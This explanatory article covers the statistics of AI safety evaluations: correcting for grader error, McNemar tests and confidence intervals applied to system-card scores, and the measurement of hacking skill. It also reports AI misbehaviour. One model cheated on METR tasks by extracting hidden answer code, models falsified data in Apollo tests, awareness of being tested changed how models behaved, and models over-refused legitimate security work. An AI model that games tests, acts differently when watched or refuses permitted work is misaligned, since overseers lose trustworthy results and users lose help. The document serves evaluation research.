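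Each of these measures is valid for a different purpose. Grading only the last response is enough when the tester has written the earlier messages to lead up to one difficult request. The rate for whole conversations is more relevant for vulnerable users, because one bad message may be enough to harm them. OpenAI reports factual errors in two similar ways, as the share of claims that are wrong and as the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. Longer responses tend to do worse on the second measure because they contain more claims.

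### How a grader model works

People can't read hundreds of thousands of responses for every new checkpoint, so developers use a grader model for most of the grading. The grader receives the written policy, the conversation and the response, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. Developers have to decide in advance how the policy treats borderline cases. For gore, these might include a surgeon's question about a wound or a war novel with one bloody scene.

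OpenAI published part of the instructions for one such grader, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which checked the reasoning of models in a hacking test. The test included a decoy, a tempting system that the model was not allowed to attack, and the grader had to judge whether awareness of being watched had affected the model's behaviour. The instructions describe the permitted target and the decoy, and specify that general awareness of being in an evaluation does not count as awareness of the decoy. Without that rule, the grader might have flagged many more runs.

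A model's score can depend on whether the tester counts a cheating run as a failure, discards it or accepts the answer. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and it found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating.

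Testers check how often a grader is wrong by having people label a sample of the responses under the same policy and comparing those labels with the grader's. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. Overall agreement with the human labels can be misleading. If only 5% of responses are unsafe, a grader that passes every response agrees with the human labels 95% of the time but flags none of the unsafe ones. The human labels are also imperfect, since two trained people may interpret the same policy differently.

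### Correcting for the grader's errors

The observed rate of unsafe responses has two parts, the unsafe responses that the grader caught and the safe ones that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true unsafe rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a grader flags 10% of a model's responses and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. In a thousand responses, about 59 would be unsafe. The grader would flag 53 of those and 47 of the 941 safe ones, so almost half of its 100 flags would be mistakes.

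These errors can also make a regression look smaller than it is. If the same grader flags 14% of the next model's responses, up from 10%, the observed rate rises by 40%, but the corrected rate rises by 80%, from 5.9% to 10.6%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the first example, a specificity of 0.93 would give a true rate of 3.6%, and 0.97 would give 8.0%. The sensitivity and specificity estimates come from a limited sample of human labels, so their error adds to the sampling error in the score. OpenAI's August card doesn't give sensitivity or specificity with its behaviour table, so readers can't make the correction.

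Specificity matters most when violations are rare, as in OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol. A grader with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 100 turns in 100,000, more than eleven times the forecast rate. Forecasting a rate this low requires either a grader with extremely high specificity or a second check of the responses it flags.

### How reliable graders are

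The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate for every model, and two studies from 2025 give reasons to doubt this. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested several widely used safety graders and found that small changes, such as a different writing style, could raise the share of harmful responses the graders missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. When the researchers altered harmful responses to fool the graders, some graders judged all of them safe.

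In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) compared 11 models as safety graders. They checked whether each grader gave consistent verdicts when repeated, agreed with human judgements, and was affected by irrelevant features such as apologies or wordiness. Apologetic language alone could skew a grader's preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Combining the verdicts of several graders helped, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to irrelevant features.

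These graders are older than the ones developers use now, so the exact numbers may no longer apply. But the problem matters for comparisons between models, because a new model often writes differently from the old one. Suppose two models each give unsafe responses 10% of the time, and the grader from the earlier example has a specificity of 0.95 for both. If its sensitivity is 0.90 for the old model but 0.66 for the new one, it will flag 13.5% of the old model's responses and 11.1% of the new one's. The new model will seem safer only because of how it writes. To check for this, the developer needs human labels for both models' responses.

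Developers can sometimes correct for style directly. Longer answers tend to score better on HealthBench, a test of medical responses, because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6. Afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, at 57.0 to 56.5.

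### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect grader can only judge what the model did in the test. A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers usually measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by searching the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested.

In some tests, models now often remark that they are being tested. In Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, GPT-6 Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved, and in one task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given its awareness of being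 tested and the short testing period.

OpenAI checked whether awareness could explain Astra's better results in a simulation of its employees' coding work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in about 54,000 tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In tasks where neither model expressed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer flags, so expressed awareness doesn't seem to account for the improvement. The check can't rule out unexpressed awareness. xAI acknowledges the same limitation for Grok 4.20, which expressed awareness in 9% of its audits.

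Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. However, the institute noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking actions outside their task. When OpenAI published the card, the institute was still investigating how much such beliefs affected Astra's actions.

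The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. It showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed similarly on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's November card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading over time, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. This would be true if the additional awareness improved the model's behaviour in the tests, but the scores alone can't establish whether it did.

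Models' awareness that they are being tested could distort a comparison between them. Suppose two models each misbehave in 4% of cases when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If the old model recognises 28% of the tests and the new one 51%, their failure rates will be about 2.9% and 2.0%. The new model will seem to have improved by almost a third, although both would behave identically in real use. Greater awareness could also hide a regression.

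OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated much like tests that it saw during training. On 9 September it added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra card that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Models recognising tests is probably a smaller problem for the main behaviour table than for staged agent tests, because the table's prompts come from real conversations, and Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 rarely mistook these for tests. But remarks in the chain of thought give only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, so no developer can yet say how much this recognition affects any particular score.

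## Deciding whether a category has got worse

A score can fall from one model to the next even if the models are equally safe. A model may respond differently to the same prompt on a second attempt, and another set of equally suitable prompts would have given a somewhat different score. These chance differences matter most in categories with few prompts. A statistical test estimates how likely chance alone was to produce a given drop. OpenAI uses the exact paired McNemar test to decide which scores get an asterisk.

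### McNemar's test

The test compares the two models prompt by prompt. It ignores prompts that both models passed or both failed, because these don't favour either model. The remaining prompts are called discordant. Let b be the number that the old model passed and the new one failed, and c the number that the old model failed and the new one passed. If the models are equally safe, each discordant prompt is a coin toss, as likely to count against one model as the other. With n = b + c discordant prompts, and m the smaller of b and c, the test computes

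p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from n. (If b and c are equal, p is 1.) This p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if nothing has changed. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05. With ten discordant prompts, a split of eight to two gives p = 0.11 and a split of nine to one gives p = 0.02, so only the second is significant.

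The formula doesn't include the total number of prompts, so ten discordant prompts count the same in a set of 50 as in a set of 5,000, although a larger set will usually produce more of them. Testing one model twice would also produce some discordant prompts, but roughly as many in each direction, so the test allows for this noise.

Readers of a system card usually can't run the test themselves, because they see the total scores but not b and c. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, uses unpaired tests instead, which treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts. Sometimes, though, the published scores are enough to work out the paired result.

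### The extremism and gore scores

On the extremism prompts in the May 2026 card, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.000, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.981 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943. These scores fit the set of 53 prompts inferred earlier, with 53, 52 and 50 passes. A set of 106 would also fit the scores, but GPT-5.5 Instant would then have failed six prompts that GPT-5.3 Instant passed. That difference would have been statistically significant, and the row lacks the asterisk that marks significance. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but if each prompt counts once, 53 is the only size that fits both the scores and the missing asterisk.

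The fall from 1.000 to 0.943 is then three prompts. GPT-5.3 Instant had no failures for the new model to correct, so all three changes went the same way, and p = 2/2³ = 0.25. An unchanged pair of models with three discordant prompts would split them this unevenly a quarter of the time. The table shows how many new failures the test needs when the old model has a perfect score:

| New failures out of 53 | Fall in score | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
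|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 points | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 7.5 points | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 9.4 points | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 11.3 points | 0.031 | 0.016 |

(The last column is for a less strict version of the test, described below.) Under OpenAI's test, a fall in this row must be at least 11.3 points to get an asterisk. A model that went from never failing these prompts to failing one in eleven would still count as "comparable".

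The gore row is much clearer, because the drop is significant however the individual results changed. The fall from 0.867 to 0.703 fits 111 and 90 passes out of 128, a net loss of 21 prompts. If the only changes were 21 prompts going from pass to fail, p would be about one in a million. At the other extreme, if GPT-5.5 Instant passed all 17 prompts that GPT-5.3 Instant failed, and failed 38 that GPT-5.3 Instant passed, p would still be only 0.0065.

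The same arithmetic helps explain why the 5.1-point fall in the sexual content score got an asterisk and the 7.7-point fall in the hate score did not. A result cannot be significant with a net loss of fewer than six prompts, so the sexual content set must have at least 116 prompts. The hate set may be smaller, or GPT-5.5 Instant may have corrected enough old failures to make the split between new failures and corrections more even.

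### What the test can miss

A test's power is its probability of detecting a real change. Suppose a category has 53 prompts, and the old model never fails prompts of this kind while the new one fails 5% of them. The test will detect the regression only if the new model fails at least six of the 53, which will happen about 5% of the time. If the new model's true failure rate is 10%, the test will detect the regression 44% of the time, and if it is 15%, 83% of the time. In a category this small, "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the new model is as safe as the old one.

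The phrase can also describe a large proportional change. In the May card's simulated conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable messages fell from 0.995 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.963 for GPT-5.5 Instant, so the share of unacceptable ones rose about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI reports that the change was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that messages in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand messages may provide little more information than the hundred conversations they came from.

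Small losses can also build up over several releases. If each new model fails two more extremism prompts than the last and corrects none, each comparison with the previous model gives p = 0.5. After three such releases, the newest model fails six prompts that the first one passed. Comparing those two models directly would give a significant result, which a developer would miss by comparing each model only with its predecessor.

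Statisticians have also criticised the exact test for being too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how several versions of McNemar's test would perform in 9,595 scenarios where nothing had changed. A test at the 5% level may raise a false alarm in up to 5% of such cases. With 35 to 60 pairs, the exact version did so in only 2.1% of cases on average. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, averaged 3.7% and did not exceed 5% in any scenario.

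The exact test is conservative, which makes real changes harder to detect. Fagerland and colleagues found that an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point change required an average of 113 pairs with the exact test and 104 with the mid-p test, though the number varies a lot with the failure rates. They advise never reporting the exact test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the mid-p test for comparing AI models on fewer than 100 prompts. With the mid-p test, five new extremism failures would be enough for a significant result, instead of six, but three would still be too few. The main advantage of the exact test is that it guarantees a false alarm rate of no more than 5%. In safety testing, it may be more important to avoid missing a regression that would reach users than to avoid investigating a false alarm.

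### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the size of a change, which a p-value does not. If testers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The textbook formula for these intervals approximates the data with a bell curve, which makes it unreliable for small test sets. For 50 passes out of 53, it gives a range from 88.1% to 100.6%, although a pass rate can't exceed 100%. For 53 out of 53, it gives 100% to 100%, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated 80,000 small test sets, with between 3 and 100 items each, to see how often different intervals contained the true score (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025). On the smaller sets, only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval contained it about as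 often as they should. The Wilson interval is 84.6% to 98.1% for 50 out of 53, and 93.2% to 100% for 53 out of 53.

The overlap between these two intervals doesn't settle whether the models differ, because comparing separate intervals ignores that both models answered the same prompts. The tester needs an interval for the difference between the models. Arawjo simulated many kinds of small test and recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to b, one to c and two to the number of prompts before applying the usual formula. Arawjo also warns against bootstrapping, a popular method that resamples the results many times, because it usually gave intervals that were too narrow for sets of fewer than 100 items.

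For extremism, the Bonett–Price interval for the difference in failure rate from GPT-5.3 Instant runs from 2.4 points lower to 13.3 points higher. For gore, even the split that gives the widest interval puts the failure rate between 5 and 27 points higher. The gore score has got worse on prompts of this kind, while the extremism score may have improved slightly or got much worse. A developer that wants to claim two models are comparable could decide in advance how large an increase in the failure rate it would tolerate, say five points, and check that the whole interval stays below that limit. The extremism result would fail this check because its interval extends to 13.3 points.

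*PresenceBench* (2026) reports failure counts and an interval for the difference as well as a significance test. Human raters found six safety failures in 72 cases with an added policy for adapting to the user's state, and one in 72 without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.116), but the interval ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. Reporting only "not significant" would have hidden that the data are compatible with both almost no effect and a serious one.

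### A category with no failures

A model that passes every test prompt in a category may still fail others. If it fails a fraction f of prompts in that category, it will pass all n test prompts with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for f gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. GPT-5.3 Instant's perfect score on 53 extremism prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.7%, or about one prompt in 18.

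Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence about drug safety, regulators expect companies to use it when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. The rule also applies to subgroups, such as one age group. The equivalent for an AI model is to count only the prompts in the category, because a thousand violence prompts without a failure don't lower the upper bound on the failure rate for extremism.

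In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the same mathematics to work out how strong the evidence from a clean result is. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model fails at some worrying rate or at half that rate, and calculates how much more likely a clean result is under the second. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of a practical size are good evidence about common harms but nearly useless for very rare ones.

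With only 53 prompts, a model that fails 2.5% of the time is about four times as likely to pass them all as one that fails 5% of the time. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to pass them all as one that fails 1% of the time. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 passes without a failure.

These bounds apply to prompts like the ones in the test, not to ordinary conversations. The calculations also assume that the grader makes no mistakes and that the prompts are independent. Fifty variations on one request would provide much less evidence than 50 different requests.

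### Many rows, many chances

The more rows a table has, the more likely it is that at least one will get an asterisk by chance. If nothing has changed and each of eight independent tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The probability for OpenAI's table is at most 34%, because the exact test's false-alarm rate is below 5%. At 2% per row, it would be about 15%.

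The August card has 21 rows of behaviour scores in four tables, covering adults, users under 18, images and simulated conversations. OpenAI compared two new models with an older one, which makes 42 comparisons. If the false-positive rate were the full 5%, about two would be statistically significant by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With eight rows, p must be below 0.00625. The drop in gore would meet that standard unless GPT-5.5 Instant had corrected all of its predecessor's failures. But in the extremism row, the correction would raise the number of new failures needed from six to nine, which is equivalent to a fall of 17 points.

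Other corrections are less severe. The Holm method applies its strictest threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each larger one. When *PresenceBench* applied it across a family of safety comparisons, the p-value of 0.116 became 0.579. The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts some false alarms and limits their expected share among the significant results. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applied it to 408 exact McNemar tests, most of them on 500 prompts each. Without a correction, that many tests could produce up to 20 false alarms on average.

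OpenAI doesn't mention a correction for its behaviour tables. Not correcting is reasonable if an asterisk only marks a result for a closer look, since a correction would hide more real regressions. A reader who searches a long table for its worst number should be more sceptical of a single asterisk, especially if the p-value is close to 0.05. A row the reader already had a reason to check deserves more weight than one that stood out only once the results were in.

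### Running each prompt more than once

A tester can reduce noise by collecting several responses to each prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words). A grader classed each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts did not get the same verdict every time. At the highest temperature, changing only the seed changed the verdict on 12–24% of prompts. At temperature zero, where a model should be almost deterministic, the verdict still changed on 5–12%, partly because the grader was inconsistent.

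With Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, a single response matched the usual verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen therefore recommends collecting more responses when the temperature is higher. The tested models are much smaller than the ones in ChatGPT, so these rates may not hold for larger models. Verdicts were least consistent for copyright requests, whose harmfulness is debatable, and were steady for all 15 self-harm prompts.

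Collecting more responses per prompt does not replace collecting more prompts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise in a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / number of runs) / number of prompts

Running each prompt more times reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of prompts. Suppose a model always passes 90% of a set of 53 prompts and passes each of the others half the time, so that its average score is 95%. With one run per prompt, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is 3.0 points. With ten runs it falls to 2.2, and no number of runs can bring it below 2.1. A tester who treated the ten runs as 530 independent prompts would calculate 0.9 points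 and might report a chance difference as significant. Extra runs can make the score on these 53 prompts as precise as desired, but a safety category is supposed to represent other requests too.

Repeated runs can help more when two models answer the same prompts, because pairing the results removes much of the variation between prompts. Across many tests and pairs of models, Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the noise in paired comparisons usually came more from the models' varying answers than from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two models that each get about half the answers right must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing the results reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to 2–4.

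All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so averaging may not help safety tests to the same degree. If it did, a developer could detect smaller changes in its small categories without writing new prompts. McNemar's test requires one pass or fail per prompt from each model, so the developer would have to use a different test to compare average pass rates.

### Pooling small categories

Another approach is to let small categories borrow information from the rest of the table. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts methods from small area estimation, which statisticians use to produce figures for districts where a survey reached few people. The idea is to pull each noisy estimate towards a shared one. In its simplest form:

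pooled estimate = w × the category's own result + (1 − w) × the average result

The weight w is t² / (t² + s²), where t is the typical amount by which true results differ between categories and s is the category's standard error. The less precise a category's own result, the more it moves towards the average.

In the May card, GPT-5.5 Instant scored an average of 4.4 points lower than GPT-5.3 Instant across all eight categories, weighted equally. The extremism score fell 5.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.2. If true changes typically differ by five points between categories, w, the weight on the category's own change, is 0.71 and the pooled estimate is a fall of 5.3 points. The drop in extremism looks more believable because most of the other scores fell too.

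However, pooling can hide a regression that affects only one category. For example, if t is 3 and the other categories' scores don't change on average, a 12-point fall with a standard error of 5 shrinks to about 3 points in the pooled estimate. The method works best when categories tend to change together, but a new safeguard or a gap in the training data may affect only one. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* therefore stresses checking whether pooled estimates predict held-out results better than unpooled ones. A developer that uses pooling should still publish the original scores.

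### Comparing scores from different cards

None of these methods makes it safe to compare a score in one card with a score in another. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 on hate in May 2026 and 1.000 in August. The table shows all its scores in the two cards, and how far each was above or below GPT-5.3 Instant's score in the same card:

| Category | May score | August score | Gap in May | Gap in August |
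|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.827 | 1.000 | −7.7 | 0.0 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | −5.7 | −1.8 |
| Gore | 0.703 | 0.604 | −16.4 | −20.8 |
| Sexual | 0.806 | 0.836 | −5.1 | −5.2 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.810 | 0.829 | −3.5 | −4.3 |
| Self-harm | 0.878 | 0.844 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.913 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.957 | 0.957 | +3.0 | +2.3 |

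OpenAI attributes such shifts to changes in its policies, graders and prompts, updates to the older models, and some variation between runs, but it doesn't explain the change in the hate score. A change to the model is unlikely to be the main cause, because GPT-5.3 Instant also rose from 0.904 to a perfect score. The prompts probably changed, because the August hate scores fit a set of 57 prompts and no number of passes out of 57 rounds to 0.827.

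In the August table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.982 on hate, 1.8 points below GPT-5.5 Instant. That difference is one prompt out of 57, which is no evidence of a difference either way. A reader who compared Sol's August score with GPT-5.5 Instant's score in the May card could conclude that Sol was more than 15 points better.

In May, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943 on extremism, three prompts below GPT-5.3 Instant's perfect score. In August, GPT-5.3 Instant also scored 0.943. The older model's score had therefore changed by as much as the apparent regression between the two models. Whether the cause was chance, a new grader or an update to the model, a difference of three prompts was too small to support a conclusion.

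For the last five categories in the table, the gap between the two models stayed within a point even where both scores moved. Comparisons within a card are therefore more dependable than comparisons between cards. The repeated gaps are some evidence that GPT-5.5 Instant really was slightly worse in the category for sexual content about children, although the May result had no asterisk. This evidence is weaker than two separate tests would provide, because the cards may share many prompts.

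### The under-18 results

The August card introduced separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI reports gains in two categories, sexual content and age-restricted goods and activities, but also says it found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. The score for age-restricted goods and activities rose 14 points, from 0.725 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.865 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

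If each prompt counts once, this rise should be statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 0.857. That differs from Sol's score by at least one prompt, and the gap is small enough that the set must contain at least 112 prompts. Sol therefore passed at least 16 more prompts than the June version, and even the least favourable split gives p below 0.03.

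The results for eating disorders are even harder to reconcile with the remark. The score rose from 0.635 to 0.808, and by the same reasoning, Luna's score of 0.810 implies at least 334 prompts. The p-value would be below 0.001 however many prompts changed in each direction, and this is also true of a comparison with any of the three GPT-5.5 versions in the table.

OpenAI may have averaged several responses to each prompt, so the sets could be smaller than the scores imply. It may also have used another test or a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Or it may have meant that it found no significant declines. That would be plausible, because Sol scored lower than the June version only on emotional reliance, where the score fell from 0.937 to 0.921. Despite OpenAI's remark, the improvements on age-restricted goods and eating disorders are probably real for these prompts. Readers could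 check this if OpenAI published the number of prompts and the two discordant counts for each row.

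## What a lower score on security tasks can mean

Calling a new model "worse at security" can mean that it is less skilled at hacking, helps more with malicious requests, refuses more legitimate security work, resists attacks less well, or writes less secure code. The same release can lose hacking skill, which makes it less dangerous, and become more willing to help criminals, which makes it more dangerous.

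| Finding | Test that shows it | Who gains or loses | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skill at finding or exploiting flaws | Hacking challenges, exploit benchmarks, simulated networks | Attackers and defenders both get less help | Whether refusals, safeguards or a short time limit held the score down |
| More help with malicious requests | Safe-response rate on harmful cyber prompts | Attackers gain and their targets lose | Whether system-level safeguards block the responses |
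| More refusals of legitimate work | Completion rate on defensive tasks | Defenders lose | Whether the model or a classifier is refusing, and whether verified users can get wider access |
| Less resistance to attack | Jailbreak and prompt-injection tests | Attackers gain, and users or third parties lose | The attack budget, meaning how many attempts the attacker had |
| Less secure code | Tests that attack programs the model has written | People who run or use the software lose | Whether the rate covers all programs or only the ones that work |

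Malicious requests ask openly for harmful help, while jailbreaks disguise the request or use persistent pressure to get the model to comply. A model could refuse almost every open request and still have little resistance to jailbreaks.

### When refusing more lowers the score

Suppose a tester gives two models the same 100 malicious and 100 legitimate security requests. A decision is right if the model refuses a malicious request or helps with a legitimate one.

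| | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 5 | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |
| New model | 95 | 30 | 165 of 200 (82.5%) |

The new model scores five points lower, but it helps with only five malicious requests, compared with 20 for the old model. Its score fell because it refuses 25 more legitimate requests. A combined score can also stay the same when a model becomes less safe. A model that refused 75 malicious requests and no legitimate ones would score 87.5%, the same as the old model, while helping with five more malicious requests.

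Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The new model refuses 15 more malicious requests and 25 more legitimate ones, so it is better on this set if helping with a malicious request does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one.

The mix of requests matters even more. If only 100 of 10,000 real requests are malicious, the new model will still stop 15 more of them, but it will refuse 2,475 more of the 9,900 legitimate ones. That is 165 more legitimate requests refused for each additional malicious request stopped. A developer might accept this to prevent attacks on a power grid, but not to prevent a few clumsy phishing emails. A reader who has both refusal rates can redo this calculation for any mix of requests, but a reader who has only the combined score cannot.

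### How testers measure hacking skill

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a prepared program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Grading is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. OpenAI used challenges about attacking websites, analysing compiled programs, exploiting running ones and breaking encryption. For GPT-5.6, it picked 63 that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%, and by September OpenAI had retired the test as saturated. These challenges are easier than real hacking in one respect, because the designer has made sure a solution exists.

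Other tests use flaws from real software. For CVE-Bench, OpenAI had its models attack 34 web applications that had known flaws, without telling them what the flaws were or showing them the source code. Exploit benchmarks usually give the model a known flaw and measure whether it can write an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It awards up to 16 points for each flaw, for steps that range from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code.

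Partial credit is useful because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test on 228 open-source projects in which models had to find a flaw and then exploit it as far as they could. Claude Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%, but Opus 5 reached the highest level of exploitation only four times, compared with 17 for Mythos 5.1. In another test, on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 5 got at least partway to an exploit in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, but Opus 5 completed the exploit in 52.4%, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

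A defender can often fix a flaw without a finished exploit, but an attacker needs one. A model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them is therefore close to what a developer would want to release to the public, even though its exploit scores look poor compared with a stronger model's.

Evaluators use simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. According to Glitchwire, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept on limited release, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% completion rate would require a success rate of about 96% per step. At 90% per step, the model would finish 3% of attempts, and at 99% it would finish 72%. A small change in skill can therefore cause a large change in the completion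 rate. The estimate from ten attempts is also very imprecise, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 60%.

Testers can count a scenario as solved if the model succeeds at least once, or they can report its average success rate. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, reported both for ten long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The count of solved scenarios is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the average is more relevant to one who must succeed quickly to avoid detection.

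### One model, two rankings

A model can also do better in one part of hacking and worse in another. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes tests that the US and UK AI safety institutes ran on o1 before its release in December 2024. The US institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best older model tested solved 35%. The UK institute used 47 challenges, most of them private, and o1 solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, compared with 46% for the best older model.

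A journalist could have used these results to report that o1 was ten points better at hacking or ten points worse. In the US test, o1 solved every challenge that any of the older models had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. The gain was small and mostly in cryptography. If each challenge counts once, o1 solved 18 and the best older model solved 14 of those, a difference that is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.125). The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on a par with the older models except in cryptography.

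### From scores to capability thresholds

Developers use skill tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

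- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Neither definition contains a test score, so the company has to judge whether its results show the ability described. In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical. It had let the model search widely used software, including browsers, for several days at a time. Sol found real weaknesses and built parts of exploits, but it never produced a complete attack. It mainly had trouble choosing which leads to pursue further.

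In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating-system kernel, along with standard research tools, and supervised the work without offering ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. In the kernel, it found a previously unknown flaw and used it to gain extra privileges within 12 hours.

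Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and some of the solutions used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place), and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

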